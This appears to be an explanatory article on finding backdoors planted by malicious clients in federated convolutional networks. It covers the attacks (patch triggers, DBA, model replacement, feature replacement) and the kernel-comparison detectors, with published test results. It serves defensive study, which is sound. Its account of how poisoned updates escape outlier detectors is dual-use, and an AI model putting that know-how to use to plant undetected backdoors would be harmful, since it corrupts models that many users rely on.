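# Detecting backdoors in federated convolutional networks by comparing convolution kernels

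## Federated learning, backdoors and convolution kernels

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, such as phones or cars. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's weights to a central server, which averages them into the shared model. The server has no access to the data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

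Image classifiers are often convolutional networks, which store many of their weights in small grids called kernels. All clients train the same network, so the server can compare their kernels and look for a client whose kernels have changed unusually. Several published detection methods rely on this comparison.

### One training round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for phones, whose photos and typed text are often too private or too bulky to upload. Training proceeds in rounds. In round $t$ the server holds a global model $G^t$, which amounts to a long list of weights, and sends it to a random sample of $n$ clients. Each of them trains the model on its own data, usually for a few passes, and arrives at a local model $L_i^{t+1}$. It then returns its update, the difference $L_i^{t+1}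 - G^t$. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the old model:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. At $\eta = 1$ the new global model is the average of the local models, and smaller values make the global model change more slowly. For example, if a weight is 0.50 and $\eta = 1$, and nine clients send updates of +0.02 while a tenth sends −0.08, the average update is +0.01 and the weight becomes 0.51.

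McMahan and colleagues give clients with more training examples more weight in the average. Much of the backdoor literature weights clients equally instead. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, explains that a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by claiming to have a huge dataset.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran most of their image tests of *FLTracer*, the detection system that compares kernels most thoroughly, with 100 clients, of which the server sampled ten per round. One of their datasets was CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes, so each client held about 500 images on average.

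Kernel comparison depends on all clients in a round starting from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models, each on its own 600 images. Averaging two models that started from different random weights could produce a bad model, but when the two started from the same weights, their average did much better on the full training set than either original model. Independently trained networks can store similar features in different places, but starting from the same weights keeps those features roughly aligned. A server can therefore compare kernels at the same position in two clients' models and expect them to serve a similar purpose.

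They will still differ, because the clients' data differ. One user photographs dogs and another receipts. Such data are usually called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). To imitate them, experimenters split a standard dataset among simulated clients using random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over ways of dividing a whole into parts. One parameter, $d$ (many papers write $\alpha$), sets how uneven the parts are. A large $d$ gives every client nearly the same mix of classes, while a small $d$ leaves many clients with plenty of images from a few classes and almost none from the others.

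Zhang and colleagues use $d = 0.5$ for most of their non-IID tests, and Dao and colleagues found values from 0.2 to 0.9 in the studies they surveyed. Two detectors with the same reported accuracy may therefore have been tested on quite different problems. Honest clients with unusual data also send unusual updates, which are the main source of false alarms for every method that looks for outliers.

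### How a backdoor gets in

The classic example of a backdoor is the traffic-sign classifier trained in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was less than one percentage point below that of a clean model, so testing it on ordinary images would not have exposed the backdoor.

In their setting one party did all the training. In federated learning a malicious client controls only its own contribution. It can poison its local data by adding images that carry the trigger and a false label, then train as the protocol prescribes, or it can tamper with the training procedure or the finished update. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that tampering can be much more effective. In a next-word prediction task with 80,000 participants,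 8 malicious participants who modified their updates were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while poisoning data alone took 400.

Researchers measure a backdoor's effect by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of distributed backdoors, exclude inputs that already belong to that class, because classifying them correctly is no evidence of a backdoor. Some papers do not state this exclusion. Zhang and colleagues treat a rate of 10% as the sign that a backdoor has been removed, which is roughly what a clean model would score on ten equally common classes if the count included the target class. A rate near 10% in their CIFAR-10 results therefore means that there is no working backdoor.

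Five attacks recur in the tests of detection methods:

- BadNets, or the patch trigger. The malicious client trains on images with a small fixed pattern of pixels and a false label. The name comes from Gu and colleagues' paper, and the update goes to the server without further changes.
- DBA, the distributed backdoor attack of Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DBA*. Several malicious clients each train on one piece of the trigger, and the attacker later presents the whole.
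- Model replacement, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The client multiplies its update by a large factor so that it survives the averaging. A single round can suffice, but the update is conspicuously large.
- Blind, after Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. The backdoor enters through the part of the training code that computes the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The original attack had nothing to do with federated learning; in the federated tests, malicious clients run the altered code.
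- Feature replacement, which Zhang and colleagues devised to test their own system. The client confines its changes to the feature extractor, meaning all layers before the final classification layer, so that the untouched remainder of the update looks normal.

Xie and colleagues reported that DBA outlasts an ordinary backdoor. On handwritten digits, 50 rounds after a one-time attack, DBA still succeeded 89% of the time and the single-attacker version 21%. This comparison deserves some caution because DBA used four attackers against one. Lian and colleagues separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger in 875 paired training runs. Adding attackers raised the success rate by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting the trigger among a fixed number of attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5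 points when both versions had the same tuning.

Dao and colleagues found that DBA was weaker than a fixed patch when the server samples clients at random, with success rates on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging of 37.8% for DBA and 58.2% for the fixed patch. A detector that catches DBA has therefore not necessarily passed a harder test than one that catches BadNets. FLTracer's tests also used twice the share of malicious clients for DBA, 20% compared with 10% for BadNets.

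### Kernels, filters and how many there are

A colour image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A kernel is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that slides across one channel. At every position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, with high values where the image resembles the kernel's pattern, such as a vertical edge.

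A convolutional layer does this for all of its input channels at once. To produce one output channel it applies a separate kernel to each input channel and sums the resulting grids. The set of kernels that feed one output channel is a filter. With 3 input channels a filter has 3 kernels; with 512 it has 512. (Some papers use "kernel" for the whole filter, so published counts do not always match.) The layer's weights therefore form a four-dimensional array:

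output channels × input channels × kernel height × kernel width

The first two indices identify the kernel, and the last two locate a weight inside it. The number of kernels in a layer is the product of the sizes of the first two dimensions.

That product grows quickly in ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that many of these studies use. Its first layer takes 3 channels in and gives 64 out, so it has 64 × 3 = 192 kernels. A layer in its last stage takes 512 channels in and gives 512 out, so it has 512 × 512 = 262,144 kernels and, at nine weights each, about 2.36 million weights. A server comparing ten clients therefore handles 1,920 kernels for the first layer and more than 2.6 million for the late one. The late layers also have larger receptive fields (the areas of the image they respond to), which is relevant to where a backdoor ends up.

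### The statistical tools

To compare kernels, a server treats each one as a list of numbers, nine for a 3 by 3 kernel. Methods in this field use a few standard tools to measure how similar two lists are and to identify outliers.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists point in the same direction, whatever their size:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result runs from −1 (opposite direction) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same direction). For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96.

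When the server compares clients by cosine similarity, the result can depend heavily on whether it uses whole weights or updates. Suppose two weights of the global model are both 1.00, and client A raises the first by 0.01 while client B raises the second by 0.01. The updates (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) have a cosine similarity of 0, but the full weights (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, because the shared starting point is much larger than either update. Plain distances are the same in both cases, because subtracting one client's weights from another's cancels the starting point.

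Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each list's average from its entries, so only the pattern of highs and lows matters. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which looks fairly close, but a correlation of −1, because one rises exactly where the other falls. Adding 10 to every entry of a list leaves the correlation unchanged, which is useful when a client's numbers are all somewhat high for a harmless reason.

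Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of coordinates needed to describe each point in a set. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first one or two directions leaves each point with one or two coordinates. For example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on one diagonal line, so a single coordinate along that line, −1.41, 0 or 1.41 from the middle, describes each of them without loss. Reducing the nine weights of a kernel this way normally loses some information. PCA keeps whatever varies most among the clients, which may not be the attack, because with non-IID data the differences between honest clients may be larger.

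Mahalanobis distance is distance from the average of a set of points, relative to how the points usually spread:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top} S^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average and $S$ the covariance matrix, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Imagine points with two coordinates, each with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the centre by ruler. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the coordinates nearly always rise together and (1, −1) breaks the habit.

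The Mahalanobis distance can understate how extreme a client is, because the server usually estimates $\mu$ and $S$ from the same clients it wants to judge. An extreme client therefore inflates the spread used to measure its own distance. When $S$ is the usual sample covariance of $n$ clients, the squared distance cannot exceed $(n-1)^2/n$, so with ten clients no distance can exceed 2.85, however extreme the client.

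The median absolute deviation (MAD) avoids much of this trouble. The median is the middle value of a sorted list, and the MAD is the median of the values' distances from it. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, the median is 3, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and the MAD is 1. The standard deviation of the same list is 43.6, nearly all of it due to the 100, so the 100 lies only 1.8 standard deviations above the average.

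Zhang and colleagues divide a client's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (MAD) and flag scores above 2.5. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD match the standard deviation when values follow a normal distribution. The client with the value 100 scores 65, so it is flagged.

They also overstate what a score above 2.5 shows when they take it to mean a 99.38% probability that the client is malicious. That figure is the share of a normal distribution below the point 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The score ignores direction, so about 1.2% of honest clients would exceed the threshold by chance, and more if honest scores have a longer tail than the normal distribution. The probability that a flagged client is malicious also depends on how many clients are malicious. If 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious and all 100 are flagged, about 11 of the 900 honest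 clients would be flagged too, and 90% of the flagged clients would be malicious.

### Error rates and working assumptions

Two rates summarise a detector's performance. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious clients that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign clients that it flags. If a round has one malicious client and nine benign ones, and the detector flags the malicious client and one benign client, the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 11%. A missed malicious client may plant the backdoor. Excluding a benign client keeps its data out of training, which does the most harm when no other client has data of that kind. Zhang and colleagues judge clients afresh in each round, so a client that the server wrongly excludes in one round can still contribute in the next.

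Detection by comparison requires an honest server that sees each client's update separately. Averaging needs only the sum of the updates, so it can be done with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that hides the individual updates, but this would make the comparison impossible. Researchers usually assume that the attacker fully controls its own clients, including their data, training code and updates, but has no control over the server or the other clients. They differ on what the attacker knows. Dao and colleagues assume that it does not know how the server combines updates, while Zhang and colleagues assume that it knows the detection method in detail.

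The other common assumption is that fewer than half of the clients are malicious (Zhang and colleagues allow up to 50%). The limit exists because, once malicious clients form the majority, the median can be one of their values and the honest clients become the outliers. Malicious clients must be a minority in each round's sample as well as overall. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, malicious clients outnumber honest ones in about 15% of rounds.

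## Why backdoors are hard to find in deep convolutional networks

The simplest check for a server is to treat each client's update as one long list of numbers and look for the list that differs most from the others. For ResNet-18, the list has about 11 million entries. A backdoor may alter only a small part of it, and in a deep network that part is difficult to interpret on its own. Honest clients' updates also differ from one another, often by more than the backdoor adds. A server could examine only some of the layers, but researchers disagree about which ones a backdoor changes most.

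### Small changes in long updates

Suppose a malicious client's update consists of what honest training would have produced plus a change at right angles to it, and the change has 5% of the honest part's squared length. If the honest part has length 1, the cosine similarity between the malicious update and the honest one is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.05}} = 0.976$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 13 degrees. Now suppose that the whole change falls within one layer, and that this layer holds 5% of the honest update's squared length. Inside the layer the honest part and the change are equally long, so the similarity there is

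$$\frac{\sqrt{0.05}}{\sqrt{0.05 + 0.05}} = 0.707$$

or 45 degrees. The change is the same in both calculations, but in the first one the other layers dilute it.

The feature replacement attack exploits this dilution. Zhang and colleagues argue that the untouched parts of the update mask the altered ones.

They argue that whole updates also hide backdoors because the individual values in an update are larger in shallow layers (near the image) than in deep layers (near the output), so an anomaly in a deep layer barely registers. But deep layers have more weights, which increases their contribution to the update's length. In ResNet-18, a late layer with 262,144 kernels has 64 times as many as an early layer with 64 input and 64 output channels. Each weight in the early layer would have to change eight times as much as each weight in the late one for the two layers to contribute equally to the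 update's squared length. Shallow layers can therefore mask deep ones in this way only if their individual values are much larger.

Examining smaller pieces removes the dilution but produces more false alarms. If an honest client has a 1.2% chance of exceeding the threshold in any one layer, and the layers are independent, its chance of exceeding the threshold in at least one of 20 layers is more than one in five. The problem is much worse with single kernels, because in a layer of 262,144 kernels, about 3,100 would exceed such a threshold by chance in every honest client. A method that scores kernels one by one must therefore combine the scores before flagging a client.

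### What deep kernels respond to

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced individual values inside a trained network back to patterns of pixels by setting all other values in the same layer to zero and reversing the network's operations layer by layer. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures, and layer 4 to parts typical of a class, such as dog faces. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, describes the same progression, from bars and edges through simple textures to objects. It adds that a major limitation of such work is that researchers usually rely on their own visual inspection to interpret the results. Zhang and colleagues summarise the progression as texture in the shallow layers and structure in the deep ones.

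Deep layers can respond to larger things because their receptive fields are larger. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the size from each layer's kernel width $k$ and stride $s$, the number of positions the kernel moves at each step. Working upwards from the image, the receptive field $r$ after layer $l$ is

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = s_l\, j_{l-1}$$

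with $r_0 = j_0 = 1$. Here $j$ is the spacing, in image pixels, between neighbouring values in a layer's output. A kernel of width 3 reaches one value further on each side, and each of those steps covers $j$ pixels of the image.

VGG16, another network that Zhang and colleagues tested, has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks. All its kernels are 3 by 3 with stride 1. After each block, a pooling layer keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 square, which halves the width and height and doubles the spacing. The first convolution gives a receptive field of 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 pixels and the second gives 5. Pooling adds one pixel and raises the spacing to 2, so the next convolution gives 6 + 2 × 2 = 10. Continuing in this way gives the following widths:

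| Block | Spacing of the block's inputs (pixels) | Receptive field after each convolution (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10, 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 24, 32, 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 60, 76, 92 |
| 5 | 16 | 132, 164, 196 |

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide. The receptive field reaches that width at the sixth of the 13 convolutional layers (the second in the third block) and is wider than the image in every later layer.

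These widths are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much a value in a deep layer changes when a single pixel changes slightly. They found the influence is strongest at the centre of the receptive field and falls towards the edges roughly like a bell curve, because central pixels have more paths through the network. For example, two layers of 3 by 3 kernels have a 5 by 5 receptive field, in which the central pixel has nine paths to the output and a corner pixel has only one.

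Luo and colleagues call the area with a noticeable influence the effective receptive field, as opposed to the theoretical one in the table. In their analysis of plain stacks of convolutions, the effective field's width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical width grows in proportion to that number. They also trained a residual network with a theoretical receptive field of 74 by 74 pixels on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32. Its effective receptive field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image. Pooling widens the effective field, and that network had none, so VGG16, which does have pooling, probably uses more of its theoretical range.

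Papers use these terms differently. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the whole area that can influence a value, which Luo and colleagues call the "theoretical receptive field".

A single deep kernel is almost impossible to judge by eye. A person can display the three kernels of a first-layer filter as one small colour picture and may recognise an edge in it. A kernel in VGG16's last convolutional layer is also a 3 by 3 grid, but its input is one of 512 channels computed by earlier layers, so its nine weights can be interpreted only in relation to what that channel represents. The filter also adds this kernel's output to those of its 511 other kernels, which can cancel it.

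On CIFAR-10, even the spatial pattern of the nine weights is hard to interpret. By the last block, pooling has shrunk the image to a 2-by-2 grid. At each position, four of the kernel's weights are multiplied by values from this grid, and the other five by the zeros that the network adds around the border. Nobody knows what such a kernel should look like, so the server's best reference is the same kernel in the other clients' models.

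### Honest clients with unusual data

That reference becomes less reliable as honest clients' updates diverge. Suppose each honest update has a part shared by all clients, with squared length 1, and a private part from the client's own data, also with squared length 1 and at right angles to everything else. Two such updates have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A malicious client that adds a change worth 5% of its update's squared length lowers its similarity to the others to 0.488. An honest client with rarer data, whose private part has squared length 3, has a similarity of only 0.354, so a server that excludes the least similar client will exclude this honest client instead of the malicious one.

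Three established detectors, which their inventors published between 2017 and 2022, judge each update as a whole:

- Multi-Krum measures the distance from each update to its nearest neighbours among the other updates. It keeps a fixed number of updates with the smallest distances and discards the rest.
- FLAME groups the clients by the cosine similarity of their updates and keeps the main group. It then shrinks unusually large updates before averaging, to weaken any backdoor that has slipped through.
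- DnC finds the direction along which the updates differ most, using singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. It discards the updates that lie farthest out in that direction, and the number it discards depends on how many malicious clients the server expects.

Zhang and colleagues used non-IID data to test all three against backdoors in 24 combinations of attack, dataset and network. Fifteen combinations used convolutional networks. The other nine used either a fully connected network for smartphone motion data or a transformer for driving images.

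| Detector | TPR / FPR, all 24 combinations | TPR / FPR, the 15 with convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.19% / 25.37% | 78.33% / 25.83% |
| FLAME | 47.67% / 29.34% | 49.67% / 30.05% |
| DnC | 85.88% / 18.33% | 81.43% / 18.90% |

In a round with one malicious client among ten, FLAME, at its average rates, would flag the malicious client about half the time and would also flag two or three honest clients, so about 85% of the clients it flags would be honest. In one test on CIFAR-10, the feature replacement attack still reached a success rate of 99.97% when FLAME averaged updates from only two clients. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests to show the advantage of their own system, FLTracer, which flagged an average of 99.13% of malicious clients and 2.29% of honest ones in the same 24 combinations, so they had no stake in tuning the older methods.

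Multi-Krum's false positive rate largely reflects how the researchers configured it rather than how well it tells honest and malicious clients apart. With ten clients and one attacker, their version always discards three updates. Even when it catches the attacker, it also discards updates from two of the nine honest clients, so its false positive rate cannot fall below 22.2%.

DnC detected backdoors more reliably when the data was IID (every client has the same mix). With IID data, its average TPR across the same 15 convolutional combinations of attack, dataset and network was 98.57%, and its FPR was 2.60%. Against the feature replacement attack on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, its TPR was 100% with IID data and 55% with non-IID data. Dilution alone did not defeat DnC in these tests, but the attack became hard to find when the honest clients varied as well.

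Zhang and colleagues also varied how unevenly the data was split among clients for one attack, BadNets on CIFAR-10. FLAME caught 96% of malicious clients with IID data, 67% at $d = 0.5$, and 20% when each client had images of only one class. DnC still caught 89% in the one-class case, but its false positive rate rose from 0% with IID data to 27.78%. At $d = 0.5$, DnC's false positive rate is 0.22% in one of the paper's tables and 2.33% in another. Multi-Krum's detection rate fell less than FLAME's, from 88% with IID data to 77% with one class per client.

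Detection can also fail on IID data. In *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues tested Multi-Krum on IID CIFAR-10 data with one malicious client in ten. On a small network modelled on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the attack success rate was 99.8% with Multi-Krum and 91.0% with plain averaging. On a nine-layer residual network, the rates were 47.7% and 43.2%. (The paper's text gives a rate above 99% for Multi-Krum in all cases, but its table contradicts this.) Against the distributed attack DBA, with 40 clients, Multi-Krum cut the rate from 66.0% to 4.9%. Multi-Krum can thus be useless or quite effective, depending on the attack and the number of clients.

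### Which layers does a backdoor change?

Whole updates can dilute the evidence of a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues locate this evidence in the deep layers of the feature extractor. They gave every kernel an anomaly score and checked, layer by layer, how closely the pattern of a client's scores followed that of the typical client. The agreement fell towards the deeper layers in backdoored models but rose in most normal ones. Some honest clients with very unusual data showed the same fall, so this fall alone does not identify a backdoor.

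They attribute the result to the structural content and larger receptive fields of deep layers. The receptive field explanation is not fully convincing for small triggers. One of their patch triggers is a checkerboard of 3 by 3 pixels, which fits into the receptive field of VGG16's first layer. A large receptive field is necessary only when the trigger is spread over the image, as with the separate pieces in DBA or a faint wave across the whole picture. For a small patch, a more likely explanation is that the shallow layers already respond to its edges, and the attacker's training mainly has to connect that response to the wrong class.

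An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives firmer support to the claim that the feature extractor matters. The attacker replaced only the classification layer and the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs), leaving the feature extractor's weights unchanged. After many rounds the attack success rate was 9.48%, about what a clean model would score, so the backdoor did not work. The result does not show which of the feature extractor's layers have to change. ARIBA, a detector that looks for unusual kernels in a single layer, relies on evidence for the middle layers.

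Bilgin (2021), in *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning*, arrived at a different place altogether, the biases of the final layer. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten of these, one per class. Bilgin's argument starts from the gradient, the quantity that determines how far training moves each weight. For a network with a single output and a squared-error loss, the gradients of a final-layer bias $b$ and a final-layer weight $w_i$ are

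$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial b} = (\hat{y} - y)\,g'(a), \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} = (\hat{y} - y)\,g'(a)\,o_i$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's output, $y$ the label, $g'(a)$ the slope of the output function and $o_i$ a value from the preceding layer. A false label makes the error $\hat{y} - y$ large. The bias receives that error directly, while the weight's gradient also depends on $o_i$, which can be small or zero. In earlier layers the error passes through further weights and slopes, which can obscure it even more.

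To test this, Bilgin trained a small network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, with ten clients and non-IID data. One client labelled striped cars as birds, and these images made up a third of its data. For each client, Bilgin recorded the largest deviation of any weight from the global model. Only the malicious client's final-layer biases stood out, and only for about the first seven rounds. When two clients shared the same amount of poisoned data, the signal faded by about round 5, and when five of the ten clients were malicious, there was no signal in any round. When the malicious client trained only on poisoned images, the deviation stayed high in every round.

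The backdoor mostly failed in the one-attacker runs, so they show attempted rather than successful attacks. The exception is a run with a learning rate ten times higher, in which the backdoor reached 100% accuracy. The malicious client's biases deviated sharply in most rounds of that run, though the deviation fluctuated widely.

Wilkerson and colleagues built a detector on the same idea. They compared updates to the AlexNet-style network from a malicious client and a benign one, each containing 536,768 weights and 842 biases. The last ten values, which are the output biases, differed clearly between the two. Over 50 runs on IID CIFAR-10 data, the smallest and largest of these biases were effective features for identifying attackers. Malicious and benign clients were harder to separate on non-IID handwritten digit data from 3,383 clients.

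With IID data and one attacker in ten clients, the detector lowered the attack success rate on the AlexNet-style network from 91.0% to 8.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 79.5% to 73.7%. These figures do not show that the detector identifies attackers precisely, because the rule as printed accepts a client only if its smallest bias change is above the 75th percentile for that round, so at most about a quarter of the clients can pass. Wilkerson and colleagues do not report a false positive rate. On the non-IID digits, the attack success rate was 0.84% with 10% malicious clients and 98.7% with 30%. Adding a second defence, which reverses the learning rate for a weight when too few clients agree on the direction of its change, lowered the 98.7% rate to 1.5%.

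The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Bilgin looked for the largest single deviation, which would miss a backdoor that shifts thousands of kernels slightly, and Bilgin's network had only two convolutional layers, so there were no deep ones to examine. The timing also differed, since Bilgin's attacker was active from the first round, when the global model was still poor, whereas Zhang and colleagues started most of their backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 at round 200, after training had converged. Both findings can be true if the feature extractor stores the backdoor and the final biases change only in response to the false labels.

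In that case, the biases are the less reliable signal, because an attacker can restore them without losing the backdoor. Across eight kinds of attack, Zhang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 88.3% when the attacker changed only the feature extractor's weights and 89.5% when the attacker changed the whole model. Neither Bilgin nor Wilkerson and colleagues tested their signal against an attacker who restores the biases.

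## ARIBA: looking for unusual kernels in one layer

*ARIBA* (Mi, Guan and Zhou, 2022) proposes that the server inspect the kernels of a single convolutional layer instead of the output biases. The server marks the most unusual kernels across all clients, counts each client's marks and excludes the clients with the most. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) revises the method, and the test results come from that revision.

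### From updates to marks

From each client's update $\delta_i$ (its model $L_i$ minus the global model $G$), the server subtracts the average update of all $n$ clients:

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \delta_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j = L_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}L_j$$

The global model cancels out, so the server could equally use the clients' whole models instead of their updates. Mi and colleagues found that kernels from honest and malicious updates look alike before centring, but that a person can see the difference afterwards if the attacker has not tried to hide it.

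Next the server picks one convolutional layer and splits each client's centred update for that layer into its $m$ kernels. Kernel $k$ of client $i$ becomes a vector $f_{i,k}$, which has nine entries if the kernel is 3 by 3. Mi and colleagues chose kernels because the weights in a kernel work together, but note that a server could split the update in other ways.

The server then pools all clients' kernels into one set of $n \times m$ points and computes each point's Mahalanobis distance from the set's mean, using the set's covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Because of the centring, the clients' versions of each kernel sum to zero, so the mean is zero.

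Before it can mark any kernels, the server has to decide how many clients to exclude. Call this number $q$. The server marks the $q \times m$ most distant kernels, which is as many kernels as $q$ clients have between them. A client's score is its number of marks:

$$S_i = \sum_{k=1}^{m} s_{i,k}, \qquad s_{i,k} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if kernel } k \text{ of client } i \text{ has a mark}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

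The server excludes the $q$ clients with the highest scores and averages the rest. In a ResNet-18 layer with 128 input and 128 output channels, each client has 16,384 kernels. With 50 clients and $q = 10$, the pool contains 819,200 kernels and the server marks 163,840 of them, or one in five.

In the last step of the 2022 version, the server excluded the clients with the highest and the lowest scores. Mi and colleagues reasoned that a malicious client's kernels can be either more or less scattered than those of honest clients. The revised version excludes only the clients with the highest scores, so it keeps a malicious client with unusually few marks.

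### An example with three clients

Suppose clients A, B and C each have four kernels with two weights each. In units of 0.01, the updates to kernel 1 are (7, 5) for A and (1, −1) for both B and C. Their average is (3, 1), so after centring, A has (4, 4) and B and C each have (−2, −2). The table gives the centred values and Mahalanobis distance for all twelve kernels.

| Kernel | Client A | Client B | Client C |
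|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4): 1.57 | (−2, −2): 0.78 | (−2, −2): 0.78 |
| 2 | (2, 4): 1.43 | (−4, −2): 1.43 | (2, −2): 1.63 |
| 3 | (−2, −4): 1.43 | (4, 2): 1.43 | (−2, 2): 1.63 |
| 4 | (−4, −2): 1.43 | (2, 4): 1.43 | (2, −2): 1.63 |
| Marks | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The distances come from the covariance matrix of the twelve points (with 12 as the divisor):

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 5 \\ 5 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

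The positive 5 means the two weights usually rise or fall together. If the server plans to exclude one client, it marks the four most distant kernels. Three of them belong to C and one to A, so it excludes C.

C's three marked kernels each have a Euclidean length of 2.83, shorter than any of A's, which range from 4.47 to 5.66. They stand out because in each, one weight rises while the other falls. The mark on A's first kernel is a false alarm, but it is harmless because only the mark totals matter.

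### What pooling and counting achieve

Pooling gives the server enough points to estimate a covariance matrix. If it compared ten clients at only one position, it would have ten points with nine coordinates each. Unless those points happened to lie in fewer than nine dimensions, every client would have the same Mahalanobis distance, 2.85, which is the maximum for ten clients, so the distance couldn't distinguish them. With hundreds of thousands of points, the maximum is too high to matter.

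Because ARIBA pools the kernels in a layer, it uses one measure of normal spread for all positions. Suppose honest clients typically differ by 0.02 in most kernels of a layer but by only 0.001 in a few. If a malicious client changes one of those few by 0.01, the change is ten times the usual variation at that position, but ARIBA treats it as ordinary. FLTracer avoids this problem by scoring each kernel against the other clients' kernels at the same position.

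Counting marks makes the method sensitive to small shifts across many kernels. Mi and colleagues accept errors on single kernels as long as the totals differ. Suppose each of an honest client's 16,384 kernels independently has a 20% chance of a mark. The client receives about 3,277 marks, with a standard deviation of 51. A client with marks on 22% of its kernels has about 3,604, which is more than six standard deviations higher. Kernels in a real network are not independent, so the true margin is smaller.

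The same sensitivity can give extra marks to honest clients with unusual data, whose kernels may also be slightly more scattered than average. Counting can also miss a concentrated attack, because each kernel contributes at most one mark. An attacker who changes only 300 of the 16,384 kernels gains at most 300 marks, however large the changes are.

### The tests

Mi and colleagues simulated 50 clients, five of them malicious, and the server always excluded ten clients. They used three kinds of backdoor. In a targeted backdoor, the attacker gives chosen images a false label so that the model later misclassifies those same images, for example a sandal as a sneaker. A pixel-pattern backdoor uses a group of bright pixels as its trigger, and a semantic backdoor uses a naturally occurring feature, such as green paint on a car.

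Judging by these examples, each backdoor was tested on a different dataset: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes), MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. The experiments used a four-layer network for the first two datasets and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, so the only evidence from a deep network concerns a semantic backdoor.

The attackers behaved normally until the model had nearly converged. Then they trained on a mixture of normal and poisoned images and multiplied their updates so that averaging would replace the global model with the backdoored one. With 50 clients, this takes a total factor of 50, so each of the five attackers multiplied its update by ten. Mi and colleagues measured backdoor accuracy, the share of 30 triggered images that the model misclassified as the attacker wanted.

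| Backdoor | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | Backdoor accuracy, ARIBA | Test accuracy, no defence | Test accuracy, ARIBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 0.90 | 0.13 | 88.87% | 90.01% |
| Pixel pattern | 0.83 | 0.00 | 98.85% | 99.24% |
| Semantic | 0.67 | 0.23 | 71.30% | 72.94% |

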